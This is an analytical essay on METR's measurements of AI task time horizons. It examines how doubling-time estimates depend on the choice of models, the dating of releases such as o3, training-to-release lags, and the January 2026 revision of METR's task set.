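The comparison between 70 and 104 days also mixes two lists of models. The SWE-bench list includes the November 2023 GPT-4 and stops at o1. On METR's tasks, the same six models have a doubling time of 155 days, compared with 70 days on SWE-bench. Without the November GPT-4, the doubling times are 107 days on METR's tasks and 54 days on SWE-bench. Horizons grew on both benchmarks in this period, but about twice as fast on SWE-bench with either list. SWE-bench also cannot show whether growth had sped up, because its earliest model is from November 2023 and it has no older trend for comparison.

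### The four-month figure of July 2025

By the summer of 2025, the usual description of the fast trend was a doubling every four months. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* summarized the original finding as a doubling every seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". Later in the paper, METR dropped the "possibly" when comparing the roughly four-month doubling since 2024 with other fields. Four months is about 122 days, somewhat slower than the first paper's 104 days. METR applied the strict frontier rule in this analysis, and the strict list since 2024 gives a doubling time of 118 days, although METR fitted a line with several straight segments rather than a single straight line.

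In this analysis, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. It found doubling times of two to six months in mathematics contests, science questions and programming, and concluded that its own software tasks weren't an outlier. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. The shorter doubling times are good evidence that fast growth in 2024–2025 wasn't peculiar to METR's tasks. They are weaker evidence of a speedup, because showing one also requires knowing how fast horizons in the same fields grew before. For example, the data for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, start with Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024.

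One of METR's own checks shows the same sensitivity to the first models in a window. METR had two sets of results for the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and one showed faster growth than the other. METR thought this was probably because the set with faster growth lacked data for models from early 2024.

That same month, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used the four-month trend to predict the horizon of OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-5 in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (Greenblatt 2025). GPT-5 was due about four months after o3, which had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so one doubling gave three hours. Greenblatt lowered this to 2 hours 45 minutes, partly because Claude Opus 4 had done worse than he expected. METR then measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes.

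METR measured a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. This fits a doubling time shorter than seven months but doesn't settle how much shorter. The line for the eleven models predicts 65 minutes at that date, less than half the measured value. The line for the six models since January 2024 predicts 174 minutes, and adding the November GPT-4 lowers the prediction to 115, which is slightly closer to the measured value. For o3, released in April, the six-model line predicts 87 minutes, close to the measured 94, while the seven-model line predicts 67. Neither result influenced the choice of window, so together they are better evidence for fast growth than the close fit among the original six.

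### Growth rates for single years

After GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt broke the trend down by year in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. By these figures, progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate. He counted o3 as a 2025 model because he used public release dates.

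Greenblatt's doubling time of 185 days for 2024 is hard to reconcile with METR's 104 days for the same year. Greenblatt gives no method, but comparing the best model at the end of one year with the best at the end of the next gives results close to his. The horizon doubled every 180 days on average from the November 2023 GPT-4 to o1 in December 2024, and every 136 days from o1 to GPT-5. This comparison starts 2024 from the best model available at the time, at 8.56 minutes. METR's fit starts the year with Claude 3 Opus, at 6.42 minutes, and also includes GPT-4o, which was hardly better than the November model. In METR's fit, growth in 2024 was already twice as fast as the long-run trend, while in Greenblatt's figures it was only slightly faster than the trend and most of the speedup came in 2025.

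Greenblatt cautioned that the 2025 data looked consistent with a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by growth closer to the historical average. The published horizons support this reading. The doubling time was 105 days between o1 and o3, and 208 days between o3 and GPT-5. But the second number depends on just two measurements. A commenter on Greenblatt's earlier post pointed out that GPT-5's horizon would be 2 hours 41 minutes without some spurious failures. With that value, the doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 is 146 days, and the return to the historical pace mostly disappears.

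Such large swings are normal for windows of a year or less. The standard error of a fitted slope is the typical scatter of the models around the line divided by √Sₓₓ, where Sₓₓ is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average. If releases are evenly spaced, halving the window halves both the number of models and their distances from the average date, so Sₓₓ falls to an eighth of its value and the standard error nearly triples.

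An error in a single model's horizon also distorts the estimated doubling time more over a short window, because the horizon grows less in total. At a steady doubling time of 210 days, the horizon doubles 1.7 times in one year and 10.4 times in six. If the last model's horizon is measured half a doubling too high, the doubling time calculated from the first and last models is 163 days over one year and 200 days over six. If it is too low by the same amount, the one-year estimate is 295 days.

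Comparing neighbouring years makes the problem worse, because the model at the boundary affects both of them. If the estimate of o1's horizon is too low, growth looks too slow in 2024 and too fast in 2025. METR measured 39 minutes for o1. If the true figure were 47 minutes, 20% higher, the doubling time between each year's best model and the next year's would be 161 days for 2024 and 159 for 2025, leaving almost no acceleration. An error of that size is plausible. When METR later switched evaluation software, its estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes on the same tasks, and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR had also run o1 with different agent software from most of the other models, because o1 seemed to struggle to use tools.

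Greenblatt expected doubling times of around 170 days over the next two years, rather than a continuation of the 135 days. This was shorter than his figures for 2024 and the long-run trend, but longer than his figure for 2025. He also cut his probability that AI would automate its own research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. At the beginning of 2025 he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August, so although growth was fast by METR's historical standard, it was slower than he had considered likely.

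The fast pace continued through the rest of 2025. In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days on its first task set, close to the 112 days for the original six models, and 89 days on its new one. The starting year still affected the estimate, even though the fit since 2024 now covered nearly two years of releases. On the first task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with a confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR published no confidence intervals for the fits since 2024.

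## OpenAI's o3 and the choice of date for each model

OpenAI announced o3 and showed test results on 20 December 2024, then released the model to the public on 16 April 2025. The programmer Willison (2024), who live-blogged the December event, took its title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", as a sign that there would be no new model to try. METR plots o3 at the April date. The two dates are 117 days apart, slightly more than the 112-day doubling time of the six models from 2024–2025, so moving o3 from April to December has about the same effect, relative to that trend, as doubling its horizon.

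METR's written rule dates each model by its first public announcement, which taken literally would put o3 in December. A METR researcher later explained in a forum discussion that the fit uses public release dates.

### If METR had tested o3 in December

That discussion began with the forum commenter who also wanted to drop GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the trend. The commenter argued that OpenAI's semi-arbitrary decision about when to let METR test o3 determined whether progress looked fast or slow. In April 2025, o3 was far above the seven-month trend. The commenter then imagined that METR had tested it four months earlier.

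The calculation uses the announcement dates of o1 and o3, which the commenter gave as 12 September and 19 December 2024, 98 days apart. Between them, the horizon rose from about 40 to about 90 minutes, a factor of 2.25. Seven months contain 2.14 intervals of 98 days, so at this pace the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.25 to the power of 2.14, or 5.67, every seven months, compared with 2 on METR's trend. The commenter wrote 135 days after the December announcement. Extrapolating from 1.5 hours gives a horizon of 4.59 hours by then. No publicly known model came close, so progress would have looked far behind schedule even though the models were the same.

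Other participants answered that two points don't make a trend. The METR researcher listed several reasons why one model could be off by a couple of months or by a factor of two in its horizon. For example, a company might change its release schedule, or a model might work badly with METR's agent software. METR (2026) also says the usual error bars for a single horizon are about a factor of two in each direction. The commenter conceded that METR would have used more than two models, but still expected that AI would have seemed about half a year late.

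Fitting a line to METR's published horizons for the ten models up to o1 gives a doubling time of 216 days. Adding o3 with its December date and its horizon of 94 minutes gives 206 days, almost the same as the figure METR published. This line predicts a horizon of 54 minutes for early May 2025, so o3's 94 minutes would have been well ahead of the six-year trend.

A fit to only the models since January 2024, with o3 dated to December, gives a doubling time of 89 days. It predicts 170 minutes for early May, nearly twice what the best model known by then had reached. For August it predicts six hours, but GPT-5 reached 137 minutes. The commenter is right to worry about forecasts from a short window, where one early announcement date for the last model can change the slope a lot.

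The commenter also found it suspicious that the first major release after METR published its trend was an outlier, since this can happen when a line is fitted too closely to past data. The line for the original eleven models predicts 45 minutes for o3 in April, about half of METR's measurement. Given how widely the eleven models scatter, a miss at least this large would happen by chance about one time in seven if deviations were independent, so it is weak evidence against the trend. The commenter later withdrew part of the objection after finding that o3 was "basically on-trend" without GPT-2 and GPT-3. However, removing those two only raises the prediction to 56 minutes.

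### Release dates and test dates

The METR researcher also replied that the fit never uses the date of testing. Test dates would be a poor choice. METR's page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the dates of its public reports on individual models. The report on o1-preview came out on the day OpenAI released the model, the one on GPT-4o 86 days after release, and the one on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 132 days after release. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet 38 days after GPT-4o came out, but the two reports are 84 days apart.

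This does not fully answer the objection, because companies also choose their release dates. Another participant accepted that the delay before release varies, but thought it varies too little to matter over several releases. That participant also estimated that the trend can't predict when anything will happen to within six months anyway.

A model's release date can be ambiguous. METR dates o1 to 5 December 2024, while the research group Epoch AI uses 17 December in its table of model capabilities. Using the later date increases the doubling time for the six models of 2024–2025 from 112 to 114 days.

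### The effect of o3's date on the fits

The table below compares the two dates for o3 in four windows, using METR's published horizons and least-squares method. Only o3's date changes within a row.

| First model in the fit | Number of models | Doubling time with o3 in April 2025 (days) | Doubling time with o3 in December 2024 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 12 | 206 | 204 |
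| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 9 | 179 | 175 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8 | 136 | 128 |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 7 | 110 | 100 |

The choice of date barely changes the six-year trend and changes the result for the shortest window by 10 days. Adding the November 2023 GPT-4 to that window changes the result by 26 days, so the starting point matters more.

The line fitted to the six earlier models predicts 87 minutes for the April date, which is close to o3's measured value. For December it predicts 42 minutes, which puts o3 more than a doubling above the line. When all seven models are fitted, using the December date raises their typical distance from the line from 0.23 to 0.51 doublings and widens the regression formula's 95% interval from 94–133 days to 71–166 days. The closer fit doesn't make April the correct date. The 10-day shift in the estimate is small compared with either interval.

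An analyst who prefers announcement dates should use them for every model. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, 84 days before the date METR uses for it. Using announcement dates for both o1 and o3 gives a doubling time of 97 days. Mixing release and announcement dates gives absurd results for neighbouring models. The gap between o1's release and o3's announcement is 15 days, which would imply that horizons doubled every 12 days.

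Under the strict frontier rule, o3's date also changes which models are on the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes. If o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, is dated to December 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not state of the art at release and drops off the list. The doubling time for models on the strict list since 2024 is then 87 days, compared with 113 days if o3 is dated to April 2025. The choice of date therefore changes the doubling time by 26 days under the strict rule, compared with 10 days without it.

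Growth rates for single years are even more sensitive to o3's date. Greenblatt's figures for Redwood Research, which counted o3 as a 2025 model, showed faster growth in 2025 than in 2024. Comparing the best models at the end of each period gives doubling times of 180 days for 2024 and 136 days for 2025 up to GPT-5. If o3 instead counts as the best model of 2024, these become 119 and 423 days, so growth slows sharply in 2025 rather than speeding up. The doubling time over the whole period from the November 2023 GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 160 days with either date, because moving o3 only shifts growth from one year to the other.

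The December date would also imply that the longest measured horizon did not increase for half a year. METR added Grok 4 to its list in July 2025. When METR measured GPT-5 in August, the forum user tdko wrote in *tdko's Shortform* that the previous record was Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes.

### The December model and the April model

All these December figures depend on the assumption that the model OpenAI showed in December had the horizon METR measured for the April release. This is doubtful, because OpenAI has confirmed that the two models are different.

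The best public evidence comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that tested both versions on its ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are sets of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December version scored 75.7% within a set computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium, but returned too few answers on high for a reliable score.

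The gap in scores exaggerates the difference between the models. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the December version's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model had no direct training on it. The December version could also use more computing per question than OpenAI offers with the released one. But the models themselves also differ. The released version can take in images, unlike the earlier one, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and product use. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, similarly described the production model as "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, according to BusinessGhana.

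METR's list has no horizon for the December version. Extra computing could have made its horizon longer than the released model's 94 minutes, and four months less development could have made it shorter. Puzzle scores don't establish which was true for software tasks. If the December version's horizon was 47 minutes, half as long, the seven-model fit with the December date would give a doubling time of 110 days, the same as with the released model in April. METR is at least consistent in using the April date for the April model, while the commenter's calculation combines the December version's date with the released model's horizon.

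### How the lag between training and release affects the slope

An analyst who wants to know how fast companies develop better models, rather than how fast they release them, would need the dates when training ended. Using release dates instead gives the same slope if the lag between the end of training and release is the same for every model.

The lag between internal and public models changes the level of the line. If the best public model is L days behind the best model inside a company, and horizons double every D days, the internal model's horizon is 2^(L/D) times as long. A four-month lag makes the internal horizon twice as long if horizons double every four months, and about 1.5 times as long if they double every seven months.

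If the lag grows or shrinks steadily, the doubling time changes too. Let c be the number of days by which the lag grows for each day that passes between releases. Two models that come out 100 days apart finished training 100(1 − c) days apart, and their horizons are the same whichever date one uses. So

doubling time by training date = (1 − c) × doubling time by release date

When the lag between finishing a model and releasing it shrinks, c is negative and the doubling time is longer by training date than by release date. Companies are then working through a backlog and releasing models faster than they finish them, so growth measured by release date looks faster than development was. Growing lags have the opposite effect.

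This matters more over a shorter window. Suppose lags shrank steadily by a total of 120 days over each window. Over the six years from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would turn a doubling time of 211 days by release date into 223 days by training date. Over the year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would turn 112 days into 150.

Shrinking lags between training and release still probably don't explain the whole speedup of 2024–2025. For the six models' doubling time by training date to be 211 days, the lag would have had to shrink by about 315 days in less than a year. Since a company can't release a model before training it, Claude 3 Opus would have to have been released more than ten months after its training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost immediately after its own.

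Lags that vary at random, without a trend, scatter the models around the fitted line and make growth by release date look slightly too slow, because errors in the dates flatten the line. The six models typically lie 0.25 doublings from their line, or 28 days at 112 days per doubling. Even if random differences in lag caused all of this scatter, and errors in the horizons caused none, they would lengthen the doubling time by only about 5%. Six models are too few to be confident of this, but nothing in their fit suggests large random differences in lag.

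### Changing one model's date

Correcting the date of a single model requires a different formula. If model i moves by δ days, the sum Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) in the numerator of the slope changes by δ(yᵢ − ȳ), and Sₓₓ changes by about 2δ(xᵢ − x̄). Replacing yᵢ − ȳ with b(xᵢ − x̄) + eᵢ, the model's height on the fitted line plus its residual, gives the change in slope:

Δb ≈ δ[eᵢ − b(xᵢ − x̄)] / Sₓₓ

The term with b is usually larger. Moving a model's release date δ days earlier without changing its horizon raises the model relative to the trend by δ days of trend growth. This changes the slope as much as lengthening the horizon by that amount would, making the line steeper if the model is newer than average and flatter if it is older. The term with eᵢ corrects for the change in the model's leverage.

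For a model on the average date, the term with b is zero, so changing its date affects the slope only if the model lies off the line. Dates matter much more in short windows because the formula divides by Sₓₓ, which is smaller when the dates are closer together. For the seven models since 2024, the formula predicts that moving o3 to December would cut the doubling time from 110 to 95 days. Refitting the line gives 100 days instead, because moving o3 by 117 days is a large change when the models span little more than a year.

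### When GPT-4 finished training

GPT-4 is one of the few models whose developer has published a training date. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022". OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later.

The lags of the other models on METR's list are mostly unknown, so one can only test assumptions. One assumption is that GPT-4's lag was 120 days longer than the others', which would put theirs at about three months. Shifting every model by the same lag doesn't change the doubling time, so only GPT-4's date needs to move, to 120 days earlier. In the list of eight models from March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this raises the doubling time from 199 to 237 days (the approximate formula gives 242). With o3 added, it rises from 179 to 208 days. In the six-year list of eleven models, the same correction adds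 just over one day to the doubling time of 211 days.

GPT-4 has a large effect on the shorter list because it is the earliest model there, more than a year before the average date. It also lies above the line, so both terms of the formula flatten the slope when its date is moved earlier. The correction would make growth since 2023 slower than the six-year trend instead of slightly faster. It would not affect a window that begins in 2024, so the difference between growth since 2023 and growth since 2024 would increase.

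However, a difference of 120 days is probably too large for the model METR tested. OpenAI distinguishes an early version, which was trained to follow instructions, from the launch version, which had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI describes "iteratively improving the model" after August 2022, and says it used data from earlier models such as ChatGPT to reduce false statements. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, which suggests that some of GPT-4's training took place months after it had officially finished. OpenAI's staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. METR measured this version, so its training may have ended only weeks before release.

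Training dates have the same problem. A model could be dated to the end of the first stage, when it learns to predict text, or to the end of all later training. METR suspects that training models to act as agents, which happens in the later stage, caused much of the recent growth. If so, dating models to the end of the first stage would put those gains months too early.

The first version of METR's paper lists a comparison of estimated training dates with release dates among its robustness checks and describes the results of the checks as largely unchanged. It gives no doubling time for this comparison, and METR ran the checks on a slightly different version of its analysis. One would expect a small effect over the full six years, because even a four-month error in GPT-4's date hardly matters over that period. The check provides little evidence about windows of one or two years.

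### Public access and development inside companies

Release dates are the right choice for questions about public access, such as when a business or a criminal can use a model of a given ability. They are also the only dates available for every model on METR's list. For questions about how soon AI could speed up AI research, the relevant date is when a company's own staff can first use a model, which may be well before release. The announcement date mainly affects what outsiders know, so it is useful for checking whether a forecaster could have foreseen something. But a company can announce a model before finishing it, as OpenAI did with o3.

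In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its staff expected to release a model of that ability around the end of the year, about five months later. A forecast based on public models would not have reflected this progress until then. But if the lag had always been five months, the release-date trend would still have given the right growth rate for OpenAI's internal models.

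It is hard to tell from public information whether lags became shorter or longer in 2025 and 2026, because the known intervals are measured between different events. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its training finished, according to OpenAI. The full o1 was released 84 days after it was announced, and o3 was released 117 days after, in a changed version. In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved before development ended) one week before the model's release. The date METR received it doesn't show when training ended, so these cases can't establish a trend.

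Even a modest change in the lag between training and release would affect estimates of recent growth. If a model series has a doubling time of 120 days by release date, its doubling time by training date would be about 100 days if the lag grew by 60 days over one year, and about 140 days if the lag shrank by the same amount.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has several possible dates. METR tested an early version in March 2026. On 8 May it added the result to its public list as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR publishes a horizon only once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. It also warns that publication can come significantly later than the start of measurement, so 8 May is not a sensible date for the model.

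METR measured the horizon on an early version of the model, but its rule is to use the date of public release. If Anthropic improved the model between the test and the release, the measured horizon is too low for that date. Using the test date would match the version METR measured, but every other model on the list would then have to be dated by its test too. METR's evaluation for the launch of o1, for example, also used an earlier checkpoint.

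The possible dates for Mythos Preview run from the beginning of March to 8 May, a range of at most 68 days. On a trend that doubles every four months, 68 days is a little over half a doubling, which is less than the usual error in a single horizon. If ten models were evenly spaced over two years and lay exactly on such a trend, dating the last one 68 days earlier would shorten the fitted doubling time from 122 to 117 days.

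## The January 2026 revision and the smaller list of frontier models

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced its first task set, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, and moved its tests to different software. It dropped 15 of the 170 old tasks, added 73 new ones, and updated the wording or the human completion time of 53 of the 155 it kept. Most of the tasks it changed or dropped had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

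METR then measured new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models on its old list. The number it counted as state of the art at release fell from 17 to 11. The table gives METR's doubling times before and after the revision, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time on TH1 (days) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
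| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new tasks. The 20% figure is the reduction in doubling time, while the growth rate rises by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year.

### The 19 models without a new horizon

METR gives three reasons for leaving models out. Some were no longer publicly available. Some, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others were far from the frontier when they were released, so METR thought them unlikely to change the trend. This last reason is sound if the fit uses the strict frontier rule, because that rule excludes models well below the record.

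None of these reasons obviously applies to Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Each set a record on the old tasks, with horizons of 109, 114 and 173 minutes respectively. METR presents its reasons as examples, so there may be others. It added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the new list five days later, so it may not have finished testing that model in time.

METR's announcement does not name the 17 and 11 state-of-the-art models, but its published horizons are enough to reconstruct both lists. Applying the strict rule to the old horizons gives exactly 17 models. On the new tasks, the 11 are the GPT-4 versions of March and November 2023, GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Least-squares lines fitted to the listed models' horizons reproduce METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2023 to within a day on both task sets.

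The doubling times since 2024 don't match METR's. The same lists give 132 days on the old tasks and 96 on the new ones, while METR reports 109 and 89. METR must have used different models or a different date range for these two fits.

### Why the six-year figure did not move

For the full period, METR combined the new horizons with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The 14 models on this combined list have an average release date of 9 November 2023, three days after the November version of GPT-4 came out. The revision lowered that model's horizon by 57%, the largest change METR reported, but this barely affected the slope of the fitted line because the model's release date was so close to the average.

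The other changes nearly cancel out. Most models from 2024 have shorter horizons on the new tasks, which alone would lengthen the doubling time by about 3 days, but the models from 2025 have longer horizons, which alone would shorten it by 4 days. METR found that the points fit a straight line slightly less closely than before.

The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the three oldest models have nearly half of the total leverage and METR didn't retest them. If their horizons had also halved, the doubling time would be 178 days. A drop that large is unlikely for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their horizons depend almost entirely on tasks that take people a few seconds, and METR took all 73 new tasks from HCAST, whose tasks are longer. This is less certain for GPT-3.5, whose horizon falls between the two groups of tasks.

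### Which horizons made the line steeper since 2023

In the window since 2023, the average release date of the 11 models is about 1 October 2024. If a model's log horizon changes by Δyᵢ, the slope changes by

Δb = (xᵢ − x̄)Δyᵢ / Sₓₓ

Lowering an early model's horizon makes the line steeper because both factors in the numerator are negative, so their product is positive. Raising a late model's horizon also makes the line steeper, since both factors are then positive. Opposite changes at the two ends therefore add up instead of cancelling.

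The January 2026 revision lowered the horizon of the March 2023 GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and that of the November version from 8.5 to 3.6. It raised GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. METR gives these changes as percentages, which make the changes to the older and newer models look more alike than they are. On a logarithmic scale, the November GPT-4's fall of 57% is 1.2 doublings, while GPT-5's rise of 55% is only 0.6.

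The next table starts with the old list and horizons, then omits the three record-setting models that METR left out, and then uses the new horizons for some or all of the remaining 11.

| Models in the fit | Horizons from the new task set | Doubling time since 2023 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | None | 166 |
| 11 | None | 164 |
| 11 | The two GPT-4 versions | 142 |
| 11 | The five models from 2024 | 159 |
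| 11 | The four models from 2025 | 153 |
| 11 | All | 130 |

The shorter list of models accounts for only 2 of the 36 days, and the new horizons account for the rest. About 60% of the increase in slope comes from the two GPT-4 versions and 27% from the four models released in 2025. GPT-5 alone contributes 16%.

The smaller list has a larger effect when the trend is fitted only to models released since 2024. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all fall below that trend line and were released near the end of the period, so removing them shortens the doubling time from 132 to 121 days even with the old horizon estimates. Using the new estimates shortens it further, to 96 days.

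METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller share to the new software. The result for the March 2023 GPT-4 supports this, since its horizon fell by 35% on the new tasks even though METR ran it with the old software, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model. For o3, the new software lowered the horizon on the old tasks from 94 to 78 minutes, but the new tasks raised it to about two hours with either software. GPT-4o is an exception, because the new software alone lowered its horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, about the same as its horizon on the new tasks.

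The GPT-4 horizons were likely to move a lot. They lie in or near the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If a model succeeds about as often on 4-minute tasks as on 15-minute ones, a small change in its success rate greatly shifts the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models, which allow for this flat range, substantially change horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. Most of the steepening since 2023 therefore comes from horizons that depend heavily on the choice of tasks and curve.

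One release still strongly affects the doubling time fitted to this window. The March 2023 GPT-4 came out almost eight months before the next model on the list, and its time horizon on the new tasks is 1.4 doublings above the fitted line. Removing it shortens the doubling time from 130 to 104 days, which is below METR's published interval of 107 to 161 days. That interval reflects only the choice of tasks and runs.

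For the latest models, the March 2026 correction to the curve-fitting reversed part of the increase. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the horizons of all four models from 2025 fell by the full 20% and the others did not change, the doubling time since 2023 would rise from 130 to 138 days. This would almost exactly cancel what those four models had added to the slope in January.

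### Overlapping tasks and overlapping intervals

METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. However, it is only two days above the lower bound, and the old estimate of 165 days is above the new interval of 107 to 161 days.

Neither comparison is a good test of whether the revision changed the trend. As METR points out, the intervals assume entirely new tasks, but about two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1. The two lists of models also mostly overlap. If the shared tasks happen to favour recent models, they do so in both estimates. The two doubling times should therefore differ by less than two independent estimates would.

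The more the errors in the two estimates have in common, the harder it is to explain the gap between 165 and 131 days by chance. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors if the estimates were independent, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be 2.0 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The true correlation is unknown.

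METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them, and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better overall. On this view, the 131-day doubling time describes growth on a different mix of tasks and does not correct an error in the 165-day figure.

The task mix has a large effect compared with other sources of error. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation, every doubling time changed by less than 10%.

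### Lucky measurements under the strict frontier rule

Under the strict frontier rule, a model that happens to do well on METR's particular tasks can exclude a later one that is better but less lucky. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the old task set, points out that only 14 tasks fall in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes raise a model's horizon considerably. One of the original METR paper's main authors wrote in a METR note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best. The strict rule includes or excludes models based on such differences.

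Another LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, goes further and argues that METR's test can't separate models whose abilities obviously differ, because the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. This overstates the problem, because errors that the models share cancel in a comparison. On the new tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has about three times the horizon of either GPT-4 version. The test does have this problem for models with similar abilities.

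Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of these. The strict rule excluded it because its time horizon was 122 minutes, below GPT-5's 138. With the new software, METR measured 164 minutes on the same tasks, which is above GPT-5's old result. GPT-5 might have improved too, but METR did not publish that comparison. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 164 minutes changes the old doubling time since 2023 from 166 to 165 days, so excluding it was arbitrary but had almost no effect on the slope.

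Including Claude 3 Opus, which the rule also excluded on the old tasks, changes the result a little more. On the new tasks, it and the two GPT-4 versions all have horizons of about 4 minutes, so a difference of a few seconds determines whether it makes the list. METR's doubling time of 131 days is consistent with a list that excludes it, while including it gives 126 days.

The rule makes the fitted line too steep only if later models on the list benefited more from luck than earlier ones. If luck raises the measured time horizons by the same number of doublings at every date, the whole line moves up and the doubling time stays the same.

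The overestimates may have grown over time. METR's old list has two models from 2023, at least ten from 2024 and at least fifteen from 2025, so a recent model had to beat more rivals to set a record and was more likely to need a lucky result. The measurements also became less precise. On the old tasks, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. If the average overestimate had grown steadily by 0.3 doublings, or about 23%, between March 2023 and November 2025, the true doubling time on the old list would be 174 days instead of 166.

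One way to look for such a distortion is to relax the rule. Adding six models that came close to the record (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) brings the old list since 2023 to 20 models. This lowers the line by about 9% in the middle of the window, as expected when less lucky models are included, but the doubling time shortens to 156 days. On the new tasks, using all 14 models instead of 11 lowers the line by about 13% and shortens the doubling time from 130 to 121 days.

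Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo cause this because both came out in early 2024 with short horizons, so putting them back lowers the early part of the line. The comparison can't separate luck from real differences in ability. Still, on METR's data the strict rule mainly affects the level of the trend, and it has made growth since 2023 look slightly slower.

### Models that METR did not measure

The rule can only rank models that METR has tested. METR says it prioritizes evaluations used to assess risks from autonomous AI, and tests other models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, several recent releases, including GPT-5.5, still had no time horizon.

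Under the strict rule, an unmeasured model is absent from the fit, and its absence may let a later, weaker model onto the list. Gaps among the newest releases could matter most, since those models have high leverage.

In early February 2026, METR added three models that had come out in November or December 2025: Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both with horizons of 3 hours 57 minutes, and GPT-5.2, with 6 hours 34 minutes. Including them changes the fitted doubling time since 2023 from 130 to 128 days, so leaving them out in January had little effect. This was partly luck, because a missing model affects the estimate only if it is off the trend, and nobody can know that before testing it.

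The difficulty of the tasks was also a limit, and better coverage would not have removed it. METR acknowledged in January that even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

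### Does the revision confirm tenfold growth a year?

Many readers took the new figures as proof of the speedup. According to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, METR's first hint of faster growth was based on six models, and the update confirms the faster growth. The post gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the original trend.

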